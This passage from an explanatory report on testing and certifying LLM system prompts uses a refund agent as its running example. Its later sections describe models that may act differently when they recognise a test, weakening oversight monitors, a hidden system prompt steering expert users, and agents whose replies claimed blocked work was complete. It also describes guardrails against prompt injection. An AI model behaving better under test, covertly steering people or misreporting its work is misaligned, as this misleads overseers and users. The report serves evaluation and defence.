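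The team checked more than 900 broken relations by hand and judged that 62% showed a real fault and the rest were false alarms. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. The most common cause was a transformation that changed too much or too little. For example, one that was supposed to introduce a harmless misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a reader might not recognise. Other false alarms came from the software that compared answers. It sometimes failed to match two ways of saying that the answer was unknown, or treated "son" and "successor" as a contradiction when both were true.

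Rerunning a failed test doesn't reliably expose a false alarm. Cho and colleagues ran each of the 99,099 failed tests ten times in all, and 28% failed every time. Among the tests they had checked by hand, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms failed all ten times. The rate was 46% for false alarms caused by a bad transformation, because a rewrite that changes the meaning does so in every run. Likewise, a shift in behavior that recurs in every test of a system prompt may still come from a variant that gives a different instruction.

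Models can also satisfy a relation when their answer to the original input is wrong, as they did in about 27% of the tests. For example, an agent that refuses every claim passes a test that requires the approval rate to stay the same when the rule is reworded. To catch such an agent, the shop also needs relations that require a change, such as a lower approval rate when the photograph of the damage is removed from a claim.

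LLMorph changed the texts the models worked on and kept the instructions fixed, so its 18% doesn't measure sensitivity to system prompts. An operator would instead keep the claims fixed and change the prompt. Terragni suggests starting with five to ten relations suited to the system and tracking the share of failed tests whenever the prompt or model changes. False alarms matter less in such a comparison if their rate stays about the same.

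### Tools that repeat the test after every change

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay automates a comparison of this kind, checking whether an agent has become worse after a change to its prompt, tools or model. Its verdict is pass, fail or inconclusive. Suppose the agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, or 90%. The 95% interval is 79% to 96%, which includes 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive. At the same success rate, 200 runs would be enough for a pass.

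The tool can also stop early when the evidence is clear. After each run, it updates a running total that measures how much better the results fit an acceptable success rate than an unacceptable one, and it stops when the total crosses a limit. The limits must be set in advance, because a tester who stops as soon as a gap looks significant will get many more false alarms than the stated 5%. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this method took 22 runs on average instead of 100. Every agent succeeded on every run, though, and less clear results would take more runs.

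Bhardwaj's tool can compare runs by behaviour instead of success rate, using 14 numbers that describe things such as which tools the agent called and how much it wrote. Bhardwaj reports that this method had 86% power to detect changes in behaviour, while testing success rates had none. But the success rate was 100% throughout, so there was no fall to detect. Bhardwaj had not yet tested agents made worse on purpose, so it is unclear how many of the detected changes would matter to an operator.

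The tool's largest claimed saving, 100% of the cost of new runs, comes from analysing recorded runs. Recordings can show which tools an agent has used or whether it has broken a rule, but not how it will respond to a new wording, because they were all made under the old one. The shop would still have to run its claims again under the new prompt.

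## What happened when a few lines changed in a deployed product?

In two well-documented cases, a few lines in a system prompt caused faults that the developers' tests had missed. In April 2026, a limit on the length of replies made Anthropic's programming agent worse at programming. In July 2025, by its developer's account, a set of outdated instructions led the chatbot Grok to post antisemitic messages. Both companies traced the fault by ablation, removing lines from the prompt one at a time to measure each line's effect.

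### What ablation can miss

A line's effect in an ablation is the agent's score or decision rate with the full prompt minus its score or rate without that line. This takes few tests, since a 13-line prompt needs only 13 besides the original. But it measures each line's effect only when all the other lines are present.

Suppose the crockery shop's prompt contains both "Customers sometimes exaggerate damage" and "Be careful with the company's money", and either line alone is enough to cut approvals from 45% to 20%. If the shop removes only one line, the other keeps approvals at 20%, so each line appears to have no effect when tested separately. If the shop then deletes both as unnecessary, approvals rise to 45%.

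Two lines can also cause a problem only when they appear together. Ablation would find the problem, because removing either line would fix it, but each line would appear to be the sole cause. A team that tests each new line separately against the old prompt would miss the problem.

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) looked for such combined effects by building agents from five blocks of prompt text: planning, tool use, memory, step-by-step reasoning and self-review. With all five, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.210 out of 1 on questions that require facts from several documents. Removing the reasoning block lowered the score to 0.142, so someone running this ablation would have concluded that the block was useful. But adding it to a prompt that had only the tool-use block also lowered the score, from 0.284 to 0.217.

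Those figures come from a single round of 100 questions. Over ten rounds, adding the reasoning block to the tool block lowered the score by only 0.018, which could be chance, and none of the 20 largest reversals was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Liu also found that adding up the blocks' separate effects explained 92% of the variation between the 32 possible combinations. This is weaker evidence against combined effects than the 92% suggests, because the presence or absence of the tool block alone accounts for about 86% of the variation, and the other blocks' separate effects explain less than half of the rest. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the combinations that Liu tried barely differed.

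Testing every combination of lines would settle the matter, but each extra line doubles the number of prompts. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, needed 8,192 prompts to test seven instructions and ten worked examples on one question, "3+2=". Testing every combination of lines in a 13-line prompt would take the same number. The parts' separate effects explained 72% of the variation in Mistral-7B's scores and 77% in GPT-OSS-20B's. The scores were calculated from the models' probabilities without random sampling, so the remaining variation probably reflects how the parts combined. A compromise that takes fewer tests is to remove lines in pairs as well, which adds 78 tests for 13 lines.

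### A length limit in Claude Code

The April 2026 case involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the new model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote more than its predecessor, which made it better at hard problems but used more tokens. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final responses at 100. Only the second cap had an exception for tasks that needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline on the chosen evaluations (sets of test tasks), and Anthropic released the line with Opus 4.7 on April 16.

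Anthropic then ran more ablations on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the line on April 20. Anthropic doesn't explain why shorter text led to worse code. The agent may use the text between tool calls to work out its next step, much as the models in Shimgekar and colleagues' experiment needed room to write down their arithmetic.

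Anthropic says the line caused the damage "in combination with other prompt changes". Testing one line alone can easily miss such an effect, but the company doesn't identify the other changes or the prompt it used in the first round of tests.

A drop of 3% is also hard to detect. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared coding agents with unchanged reruns of the same agents. They calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a gap of about 12 percentage points only half the time, while one with 445 tasks detects a gap of about 5 points 80% of the time. Detecting a 3-point gap 80% of the time would take roughly 1,200 tasks. Searching through many evaluations will also turn up some drops by chance. The similar result in two models makes chance a less likely explanation here, but Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or reruns. Acting on thin evidence was reasonable because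 removing the line had little downside.

Users deserve some of the credit for the line's quick removal, though they may not have noticed the line itself. Anthropic began investigating their complaints in early March, weeks before the line existed, and traced the earlier ones to two unrelated faults: a lower default reasoning setting and a bug that deleted the agent's past reasoning. Without that investigation, which was still under way when the company released the line, the line might have lasted much longer than four days.

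Anthropic announced several new controls:

- It would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continue its ablations.
- It had built tools that make prompt changes easier to review, and told its developers to restrict model-specific instructions to the model concerned.
- Any change that might make the agent less capable would get a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual release.
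- More of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code instead of the version for testing new features.

The restriction to one model addresses a clear mistake, because the length limit was written to correct Opus 4.7's habits but also applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Continued ablation will help less with the combined effects of several lines if Anthropic still removes only one line at a time.

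### Old instructions in Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where it replies publicly to users who tag it. On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement that the web page *Groks instructies* reproduces in full, xAI said that a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before had accidentally added 11 old instructions to the model's input. Staff saw bad replies in the morning, and xAI disabled the account at 3:13 p.m., 16 hours after the update.

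xAI's ablations identified three of the 11 instructions as the cause, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) also quotes. One said that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and "Reflect that in your response". The last told it to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and not to repeat the original post.

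xAI blamed the instruction about tone for making Grok follow earlier posts in a thread when it should have answered responsibly or refused. It described the other effects without assigning them to particular lines. In some cases Grok set aside its core values to be engaging, which points to the line about engaging replies, and it reinforced views that users had already expressed, including hate speech. xAI didn't say separately what the line about political correctness did. It also gave no rates, so its statement doesn't show whether any one of the lines would have been enough.

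The historian Angus Johnston disputed this account. According to TechCrunch's report *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (2025), he pointed out that Grok started one of the most widely shared antisemitic exchanges, with no earlier bigoted posts in the thread, and continued while several users objected. Copying the tone of a thread can't explain that example, though the line about offending people might.

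xAI says that it tests each new model by itself and then with Grok's prompt and tools, using a range of the kinds of people found on X. But the faulty update changed the prompt without changing the model, and added text that nobody had meant to include. Even thorough tests of the intended prompt would have missed it. To check the repair, xAI deleted the added instructions and replayed the threads that had set off the bad replies. The crockery shop could guard against the same fault by saving the complete text that its software sends to the model and testing that, instead of the file in which it keeps its prompt.

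### The changes xAI meant to make

The accident came just after xAI deliberately changed Grok's instructions. PolitiFact reports that over the July 4 weekend, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) adds that such claims had to be substantiated. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", so the change was partly meant to alter its political answers.

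The Grok case therefore mixes intended and unintended effects. The rightward shift that users saw in Grok's answers may have come from the deliberate edit, but xAI plainly didn't want Grok to praise Hitler. The two causes are hard to separate because both sets of instructions told Grok not to worry about political correctness. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* links the antisemitic posts to the deliberate instruction, while xAI's statement attributes them only to the accidental ones. To tell the causes apart, xAI would have had to test each set of instructions with and without the other.

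To test how the prompts affected political answers, New York Times reporters put 41 questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the May 16 prompt, Grok's answer named neither side, citing a lack of "neutral statistics". Under the July 6 prompt, its answer was that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

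By July 11, after further edits, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). If 21 answers moved right and 14 left, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about three times in ten, so these counts alone are weak evidence of an overall push. They do show that the apparent aim of an edit is a poor predictor of its effect on a particular question.

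The Decoder reports that a business version of Grok without these instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. This is better evidence that the prompt caused the slant. On July 15, xAI brought back an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers.

### Removing most of a prompt

A year later, Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), by Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, reports that the company found "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations".

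The rule about comments, the notes programmers leave in code, shows why some lines had become unnecessary. Claude Code's old prompt told the agent to write none by default and never more than one short line. This was wrong for some users and for very complex code, but Anthropic accepted that because older models wrote so many incorrect comments. The new prompt tells the agent to match the surrounding code. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, found that the rule changed five times across 493 releases of Claude Code. Its strictest version, which banned comments unless the user asked for them, was in 186 of those releases.

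A prompt tuned to an older model therefore corrects habits that a newer model may not have. These corrections can push the new model too far the other way or conflict with users' requests. Shihipar describes requests in which one instruction called for suitable documentation and another banned comments. Newer models usually inferred what the user wanted, but needed more reasoning to do so. An operator who switches models but keeps the old prompt is running an untested combination.

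Removing corrections from a prompt is also risky, because an older model may still need them. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that Anthropic now has a different prompt for each model and that older models keep the full version. Developers who want to prune a prompt also need to know why each line is there, and often nobody wrote it down. Paixão and colleagues traced 496 changes to the instructions and tool definitions of four open-source agents, and only 48% came with a direct explanation of why that text had changed.

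The 80% figure applies only to the system prompt, which is a small part of the model's input. In the latest release that Paixão and colleagues captured, from August 2026, the system prompt made up 13% of Claude Code's first request and tool definitions made up 77%. Anthropic also moved some of the removed text instead of deleting it. It put instructions for using tools into the tool descriptions, and instructions for reviewing code into files that the agent loads when it needs them.

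Removing many lines together avoids the main weakness of ablation, because it would expose a loss that appears only when several lines are gone. But a finding of no measurable loss is only as reliable as the evaluations, and the April length limit had also passed Anthropic's first set. When Willison asked whether the team could be sure that a prompt edit improved the product, Wu said, "We don't have complete confidence". Coding evaluations can also miss habits that annoy people, such as stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. The team is using users' complaints to build separate tests for these habits.

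Outside evidence makes the result believable. Liu and Han compared Claude Code with mini-SWE-agent, which sends far less text with each step, on about 450 programming tasks. Averaged over four models, the share of tasks solved differed by only 0.2 percentage points. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested 35 successive releases of the agent Qwen Code on one fixed model. According to Liu and Han's summary, token use nearly doubled with no significant gain in score. Both comparisons changed the agents' tools and software as well as their prompts.

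In guidance for GPT-5.6 that Willison quotes, OpenAI says shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal coding tests and cut token use by 41–66%. Neither company has published a line-by-line breakdown, so it is unclear which deletions mattered.

### Who noticed, and how soon

| Change | Tests before release | What the tests missed | Who noticed | How long it took |
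|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit in Claude Code | Several weeks on a chosen set of evaluations | A 3% drop on another evaluation | Anthropic, while investigating users' complaints | Removed after 4 days |
| Old instructions added to Grok | General tests of the model and of Grok's intended prompt | Text that the software added by accident | xAI's staff and users of X | Seen the next morning; account disabled after 16 hours |
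| Deliberate edits to Grok | The same general tests, by xAI's account | Political answers that moved in both directions | Users saw a rightward tilt; the Times measured shifts both ways | Users within days; the Times by early September |

The most offensive fault was found fastest because anyone could recognise it from a single public reply. The length limit left no such evidence. If the 3% drop means three percentage points, a programmer would have seen about one extra failure in every 33 tasks, which is hard to notice because every agent fails sometimes. Anthropic says it had trouble telling the first complaints in March from the normal variation in user feedback, even though those complaints concerned faults that lasted for weeks.

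## What can validation before deployment guarantee, and what can it not?

Testing can show, with a chosen confidence, that the failure rate of one exact prompt and model is below a chosen level on cases like those tested. If 300 independent cases produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 1.0% at 95% confidence. Testing alone can't give a stronger kind of guarantee, and this one no longer holds if the prompt, the model or the mix of cases changes.

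### The bound from 300 clean cases

Suppose the crockery shop draws 300 recent claims at random, runs the refund agent once on each, and finds that every decision matches the answer key its staff wrote. If the agent's true failure rate is r, it gets a random claim right with probability 1 − r and all 300 right with probability (1 − r)³⁰⁰. The shop then finds the rate at which so clean a result would happen only 5% of the time:

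(1 − r)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1.0%.

If an agent passes all n test cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. With any higher failure rate, the test would have turned up at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a failure.

The 95% describes the test, not this particular agent. A team that tested many agents with failure rates above 1.0% would wrongly pass fewer than 5% of them. But if every agent the team built had a failure rate above 1.0%, so would every agent that passed.

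The 300 cases also have to be independent. With 30 claims run ten times each, the bound could be as high as 9.5%.

When some cases fail, the shop can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. For k failures in n cases, the bound is the rate r at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) rⁱ (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i cases out of n. The answer is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which statistical software can compute. With k = 0, the formula reduces to the one for a clean result.

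Choosing the best of several prompts weakens the bound, for the same reason that testing many variants produces false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error by the number of prompts, so each of 20 prompts gets 0.25%. The correction holds even when the prompts share the same claims and tend to fail together.

| Failures in 300 cases | Observed rate | Bound for a single prompt | Bound when choosing among 20 |
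|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% | 7.4% |

That is a fairly small increase for trying 20 prompts. The shop could bring the bound for a clean prompt back to 1.0% by testing about 600 claims instead of 300.

### Prompt Risk Control

Bounds of this kind are the basis of a general method for choosing prompts, which Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) set out in *Prompt Risk Control*. It has five steps:

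1. List the candidate prompts and collect a sample of requests like those the model will receive in use.
2. Run every prompt on the sample and give each reply a loss, usually from 0 (good) to 1 (bad).
3. Choose a risk measure, such as the average, that summarises the losses across all users.
4. Calculate an upper bound on that risk for each prompt.
5. Keep the prompts whose bound is below a limit α, and deploy whichever of them does best on something else, such as helpfulness.

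With probability at least 1 − δ, every prompt the method keeps has a true risk of at most α. This guarantee covers all the kept prompts at once, so the operator can reuse the same sample to choose among them. In the paper's example, a company combines five system prompts with five worked examples to make 25 candidates. It wants 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of replies will score below 0.05 for toxicity.

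Graded scores can need more data than yes-or-no results. One option for bounding the average loss is Hoeffding's bound, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed average, where n is the number of cases and 1 − δ is the confidence level. With 300 cases and no observed loss, it gives 7.1% at 95% confidence, compared with 1.0% from Clopper–Pearson for yes-or-no results, because Hoeffding's bound allows for scores that vary as widely as possible. Zollo and colleagues also offer a tighter version.

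The method's main attraction is that it offers a choice of risk measures. Suppose one refund agent overpays every customer by £1, and another overpays one customer in 100 by £100. Their average losses are equal, but they differ in conditional value at risk, which is the average loss among the worst cases. For the worst 1% of refunds, it is £1 for the first agent and £100 for the second. The method can also bound how unequally losses fall across users, or the gap between two groups.

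### Why rewriting a prompt on the same cases breaks the bound

Developers rarely write all their prompts in advance. They test one, read the failures, rewrite it and test again on the same cases. The new prompt then depends on those cases, so a high score on them is poor evidence that it will do well on others. A prompt that listed all 300 claims with their correct decisions would score perfectly but might get every new claim wrong.

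Dividing the 5% by the number of prompts tried doesn't fix this, because different results would have led the developer to write different prompts. The correction has to cover every prompt that any set of results could have led to, and the number of those prompts depends on how much the developer learns from each test. The table assumes ten tests in a row on the same 300 cases, with one prompt producing no failures.

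| What the developer learns after each test | Prompts the correction must cover | Bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as all ten prompts were written beforehand | 10 | 1.8% |
| Whether the prompt passed | 1,023 | 3.3% |
| The number of failures | About 2 × 10²² | 17% |
| Which cases failed | About 2²⁷⁰⁰ | Over 99% |

The developer in the last row may still have an excellent prompt, but the test can no longer prove it. The simplest fix is to test the final prompt once on 300 fresh cases, which restores the 1.0% bound. If fresh cases are scarce, the developer can use a reusable holdout, a protected set of cases that releases only a little information after each test. The table suggests that a small leak weakens the bound only slightly.

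### CPS and CRISP

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, November 2026) applies both approaches to system prompts. Its guardrails are ordinary language models whose system prompt tells them to either block or allow a text. The aim is for them to allow as many harmless texts as possible while keeping the share of attacks they miss below a limit α.

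Certified prompt search, or CPS, uses a fixed list of prompts:

1. Split the labelled texts at random into training, certification and test sets.
2. Draw 20 random samples from the training set, and have an automatic prompt writer produce one prompt from each.
3. Run all 20 prompts on the certification set and calculate a Clopper–Pearson bound on each one's missed-attack rate, with the Bonferroni correction.
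4. Discard any prompt whose bound is above α.
5. Of the rest, deploy the prompt that allows the most harmless texts. If none is left, deploy nothing.

CRISP, the other procedure, rewrites prompts as it goes. In each of 20 rounds, a language model edits up to two prompts. It loosens the best prompt that already meets the limit, using examples of harmless texts that the prompt blocked, and tightens the most promising one that doesn't, using attacks that it missed. All these examples come from the training set. A reusable holdout called Guess-and-Check then assesses each new prompt:

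1. It calculates a bound from the training set. If that is already above α, it rejects the prompt without consulting the protected attacks.
2. Otherwise it calculates a bound from the protected attacks. If the training bound is the more cautious of the two, it releases only the training bound, so the search learns just that the check succeeded.
3. If the check fails, it releases a coarsely rounded version of the protected result and charges the failure to a limited budget. The search stops when no valid rounding is left.

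Guess-and-Check gives each new check a smaller share of the permitted error, based on how many different sets of answers it could have released so far, and the shares add up to at most δ. The search never uses the harmless texts in the certification set, so they are still fresh for the final choice.

The team tested both procedures at 90% confidence. The table shows the results on BIPIA, a dataset of attacks hidden in otherwise harmless material. ProTeGi is an ordinary prompt optimiser with no limit on risk.

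| Method | Limit on missed attacks | GPT-4o-mini: attacks missed | GPT-4o-mini: harmless texts allowed | GPT-5.4-mini: attacks missed | GPT-5.4-mini: harmless texts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | None | 60% | 90% | 38% | 93% |
| ProTeGi | None | 19% | 80% | 15% | 78% |
| CPS | 10% | 6% | 84% | No prompt certified | No prompt certified |
| CRISP | 10% | 2% | 58% | 1% | 78% |
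| CPS | 20% | 12% | 86% | No prompt certified | No prompt certified |
| CRISP | 20% | 11% | 86% | 14% | 85% |
| CPS | 30% | 25% | 88% | 17% | 86% |
| CRISP | 30% | 20% | 86% | 18% | 89% |

Across this dataset and three others, the missed-attack rate on the test set stayed within the limit in all 24 cases where a procedure certified a prompt. CRISP certified a prompt in all 12 prompt-injection settings, while CPS certified no prompt in four of them.

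These guarantees are real but modest. The strictest limit still allows one attack in ten through, and meeting it may require blocking many harmless texts. With GPT-4o-mini, CRISP's strictest prompt blocked 42% of harmless texts, while CPS met the same limit and blocked 16%. Certification also doesn't always produce the better prompt. On a task about leaked system prompts, the ordinary optimiser MIPROv2 missed fewer attacks than CRISP (6% against 8%) and allowed more harmless texts (65% against 60%).

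The paper also gives a loose guarantee about usefulness. With 20 prompts and 300 harmless texts, it ensures with 95% confidence only that the chosen prompt's pass rate is within about 21 percentage points of the best certified prompt's.

An operator could apply CPS to an agent's decisions by treating a wrongly approved refund, for example, as a missed attack. But the experiments covered only single yes-or-no verdicts at temperature 0, not agents that act over many steps.

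### What the bound leaves out

Any edit to the prompt ends the guarantee. If somebody at the shop changes "approve only if" to "refuse if not", the old bound doesn't apply to the new text, even if the two rules look alike to a reviewer. Retesting on the same 300 claims doesn't fully restore the guarantee, because failures on those claims may have prompted the edit. The shop would need new claims or a reusable holdout.

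A new model version has the same effect. Zollo and colleagues' method works with a model that an operator can reach only through a provider's service, but it requires that nobody change the model without the operator knowing. Jawad and colleagues likewise warn that changing the model can invalidate a certificate.

The guarantee also depends on the traffic. Suppose the agent fails on 0.2% of ordinary claims and on 20% of claims involving a new courier's damage report. If those reports make up 2% of claims, the overall failure rate is 0.6%. If the shop then switches most of its parcels to that courier and their share rises to 15%, the failure rate becomes 3.2%, with no change to the agent. Zollo and colleagues extend some, but not all, of their bounds to traffic that differs from the test sample.

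Attackers change the traffic on purpose. A fraudster with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Jawad and colleagues simulated an attacker who could send many versions of the same attack to a GPT-4o-mini guardrail. With MIPROv2's prompt, 80% of the attacks succeeded within 40 attempts, compared with no more than 7% within 100 attempts for CRISP's strictest prompt. However, that strictest prompt also blocked 42% of harmless texts, and the certificate doesn't cover repeated attempts.

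A bound applies only to the failures that the test counts. The shop's 300 clean decisions would be no evidence about whether the agent insults customers or reveals their addresses. Anthropic's limit on reply length passed weeks of evaluations because the damage showed up on an evaluation that wasn't in the chosen set. An operator can measure several harms at once, but must divide the permitted chance that a bound is wrong among them. With five harms and no failures of any kind in 300 cases, the bound on each is 1.5% instead of 1.0%.

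An overall failure rate can hide a group for whom the agent always fails. A 1% rate could mean that every customer has a 1% chance of a wrong decision, or that the agent wrongly refuses every claim written in Welsh and Welsh claims are 1% of the traffic. A random sample of 300 claims would contain about three Welsh ones. If the agent handled all three correctly, that would show only that its failure rate on Welsh claims is below 63%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 Welsh claims with no failures. Jawad and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure, the average share of harmless texts allowed, can also hide unequal treatment of different users.

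### From one decision to fifty

A low bound on the failure rate of a single decision can still allow frequent failures in tasks that involve many decisions. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, at least one will go wrong in about 39% of tasks (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Keeping the failure rate of the whole task below 1% requires a rate of about 0.02% per step, and showing that takes about 15,000 test steps without a failure.

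Systematic errors break the independence assumption in this calculation, because the model reads the same system prompt at every step. Suppose the agent misreads a rule about teapots, and 1% of tasks involve teapots. If it fails at all 50 steps of those tasks and at no step of any other, the failure rate is 1% both per step and per task. If the same number of bad steps were spread out so that no task had more than one, half of all tasks would fail. A failure rate of 1% per step can therefore mean that anywhere from 1% to 50% of tasks fail.

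The shop can avoid the problem by testing complete tasks. If 300 independent tasks all succeed, the failure rate per task is below about 1.0% at 95% confidence, no matter how the steps within a task depend on each other.

Running an agent three times and taking the majority verdict, a common safeguard, also fails to correct systematic errors. If each run were independently wrong in 1% of cases, the majority would be wrong in about 0.03%. But if the prompt's wording causes the same error in all three runs, the majority is still wrong in 1% of cases.

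### Models that suspect a test

All these bounds assume that the agent behaves the same way in a test case as in a real one, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Libert and colleagues couldn't rule this out for the models that never traded on the inside tip, because those models may have learned to recognise the published scenario in training.

A published scenario is probably easier to recognise as a test than a routine claim for a broken plate. But if a model behaved better when tested, adding more test cases wouldn't reveal it, since the model could recognise those as tests too. The shop can reduce this risk by replaying real claims through the software that handles live claims.

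An operator can also keep monitoring the agent after deployment, though this is getting harder. Operators commonly have a second language model review an agent's actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make this kind of monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind that post, adds that some are weakening faster than the team expected. A refund agent is easier to monitor than most, because the payment log records what it did whether or not its reasoning is informative.

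### Experts who followed a hidden instruction

Many operators rely on a person to check an agent's work. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, suggests that this check is less independent than it looks. Fifty analysts experienced in estimating causes and effects spent about an hour working with Claude Code to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory programme.

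The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure a farm's success by yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option a hidden system prompt told the agent to favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the prompt also told the agent to stay honest and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

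Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed with them. Afterwards, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. No participant guessed that the agent's preferences had been set in advance.

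The agent also had an assigned preference on the final recommendation. That preference shifted participants' recommendations by an estimated 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But the four earlier coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the trial doesn't show that experts overlook an agent's errors. It also involved a single task with invented data, in a subject new to the participants. In *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* (2026), Lasser describes the task as fairly low-stakes and neutral in values, and suspects that people are harder to sway when a task matters more to them. Few operators would tell an agent to argue for one side, but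 an agent can favor certain options without that instruction. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

If a shop's staff see the agent's reasons when they review its verdicts, they could easily end up endorsing whatever default the prompt's wording supplied. A borderline claim has no obvious error for them to catch. At least for the answer key, staff should record their own decisions before seeing the agent's. In *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), Turner suggests giving the agent standing instructions to make its choices explicit and explain why a competent person might choose differently. That seems sensible, but the trial didn't test it.

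### Rules enforced in code

Software can enforce some rules, so that they don't depend on how the model reads them. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, September 2026) compared agents that had their rules in text with agents whose rules were enforced by software. Each agent managed a project, such as buying from a supplier, over 44 turns of conversation. The user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and mentioned finished ones again. The agent had to carry out each permitted step exactly once and refuse any that were cancelled or still waiting for an earlier step. A single error anywhere in the project counted as failure.

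The team varied only how the agent received the state of the project. The agent had the conversation alone, the conversation plus an accurate checklist, or an instruction each turn such as "already done". In the strongest version, the agent got the instruction and software also blocked any action that broke the rules. The table gives the share of ten-step projects completed without error, with 128 projects per entry.

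| What the agent had | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| Accurate checklist | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| Instruction each turn | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| Instruction, plus enforcement in code | 98% | 98% | 95% |

Agents often repeated a finished step even when the checklist marked it as done. Software enforcement necessarily removed that error. A trivial program that attempted every request would have scored 99% with the same software, so the agent's 98% score reflects the quality of the software more than that of the agent.

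Adding a rule to the instructions was enough for one stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning, to complete every test project. It completed 16 of 32 projects when the instructions left out the rule that each step happens once, and all 32 when they included it. By the formula for tests with no failures, its failure rate with the rule could still be as high as 8.9%, whereas a correct software check blocks a forbidden action every time.

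That check is only as reliable as the information it acts on. To decide whether to allow an action, the software used a language model to match the user's request to a step, so enforcement moved the sensitivity to wording from the agent to this matcher. When another model reworded all the requests, the matcher's accuracy fell from 100% to just under 98%. This cut the success rate from 100% to 78% with enforcement, and from 92% to 58% with instructions alone. In a typical failure, the matcher mistook a new request for a finished step, and the software told the agent that the work was already done, so the agent skipped the step. Agents with only the conversation or the checklist did about as well as before, because they didn't use the matcher.

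Results on two outside benchmarks suggest when enforcement helps. On airline customer service, enforcing the airline's policy raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54% but did not change the rate for Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted actions the policy forbade. On a test where the agent had to recognise from free text when a task was due, enforcing the matcher's decisions lowered Qwen3.6-35B's success rate from 63% to 55%. The software refused about 22 of the agent's choices per run, and 17 of those choices were correct.

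The crockery shop should therefore use code to enforce the rules it can check against its records, such as a maximum refund of £200 or one refund per order. Those limits hold whatever the prompt's wording and whichever model is used, provided that every refund goes through the payment system and the code is correct. Deciding whether a photograph shows damage takes judgement, and using a second model for that would only give the shop another prompt to validate.

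The shop also has to make sure the agent learns of a refusal at once. In the project study, the software at first reported refusals only on the next turn, and Qwen3.6-35B's reply read as though the work was complete in 70 of 86 refusals. When the software reported refusals within the same turn, this happened in none of 89 refusals. Without that change, a customer could receive a message confirming a £250 refund that the payment system had blocked.
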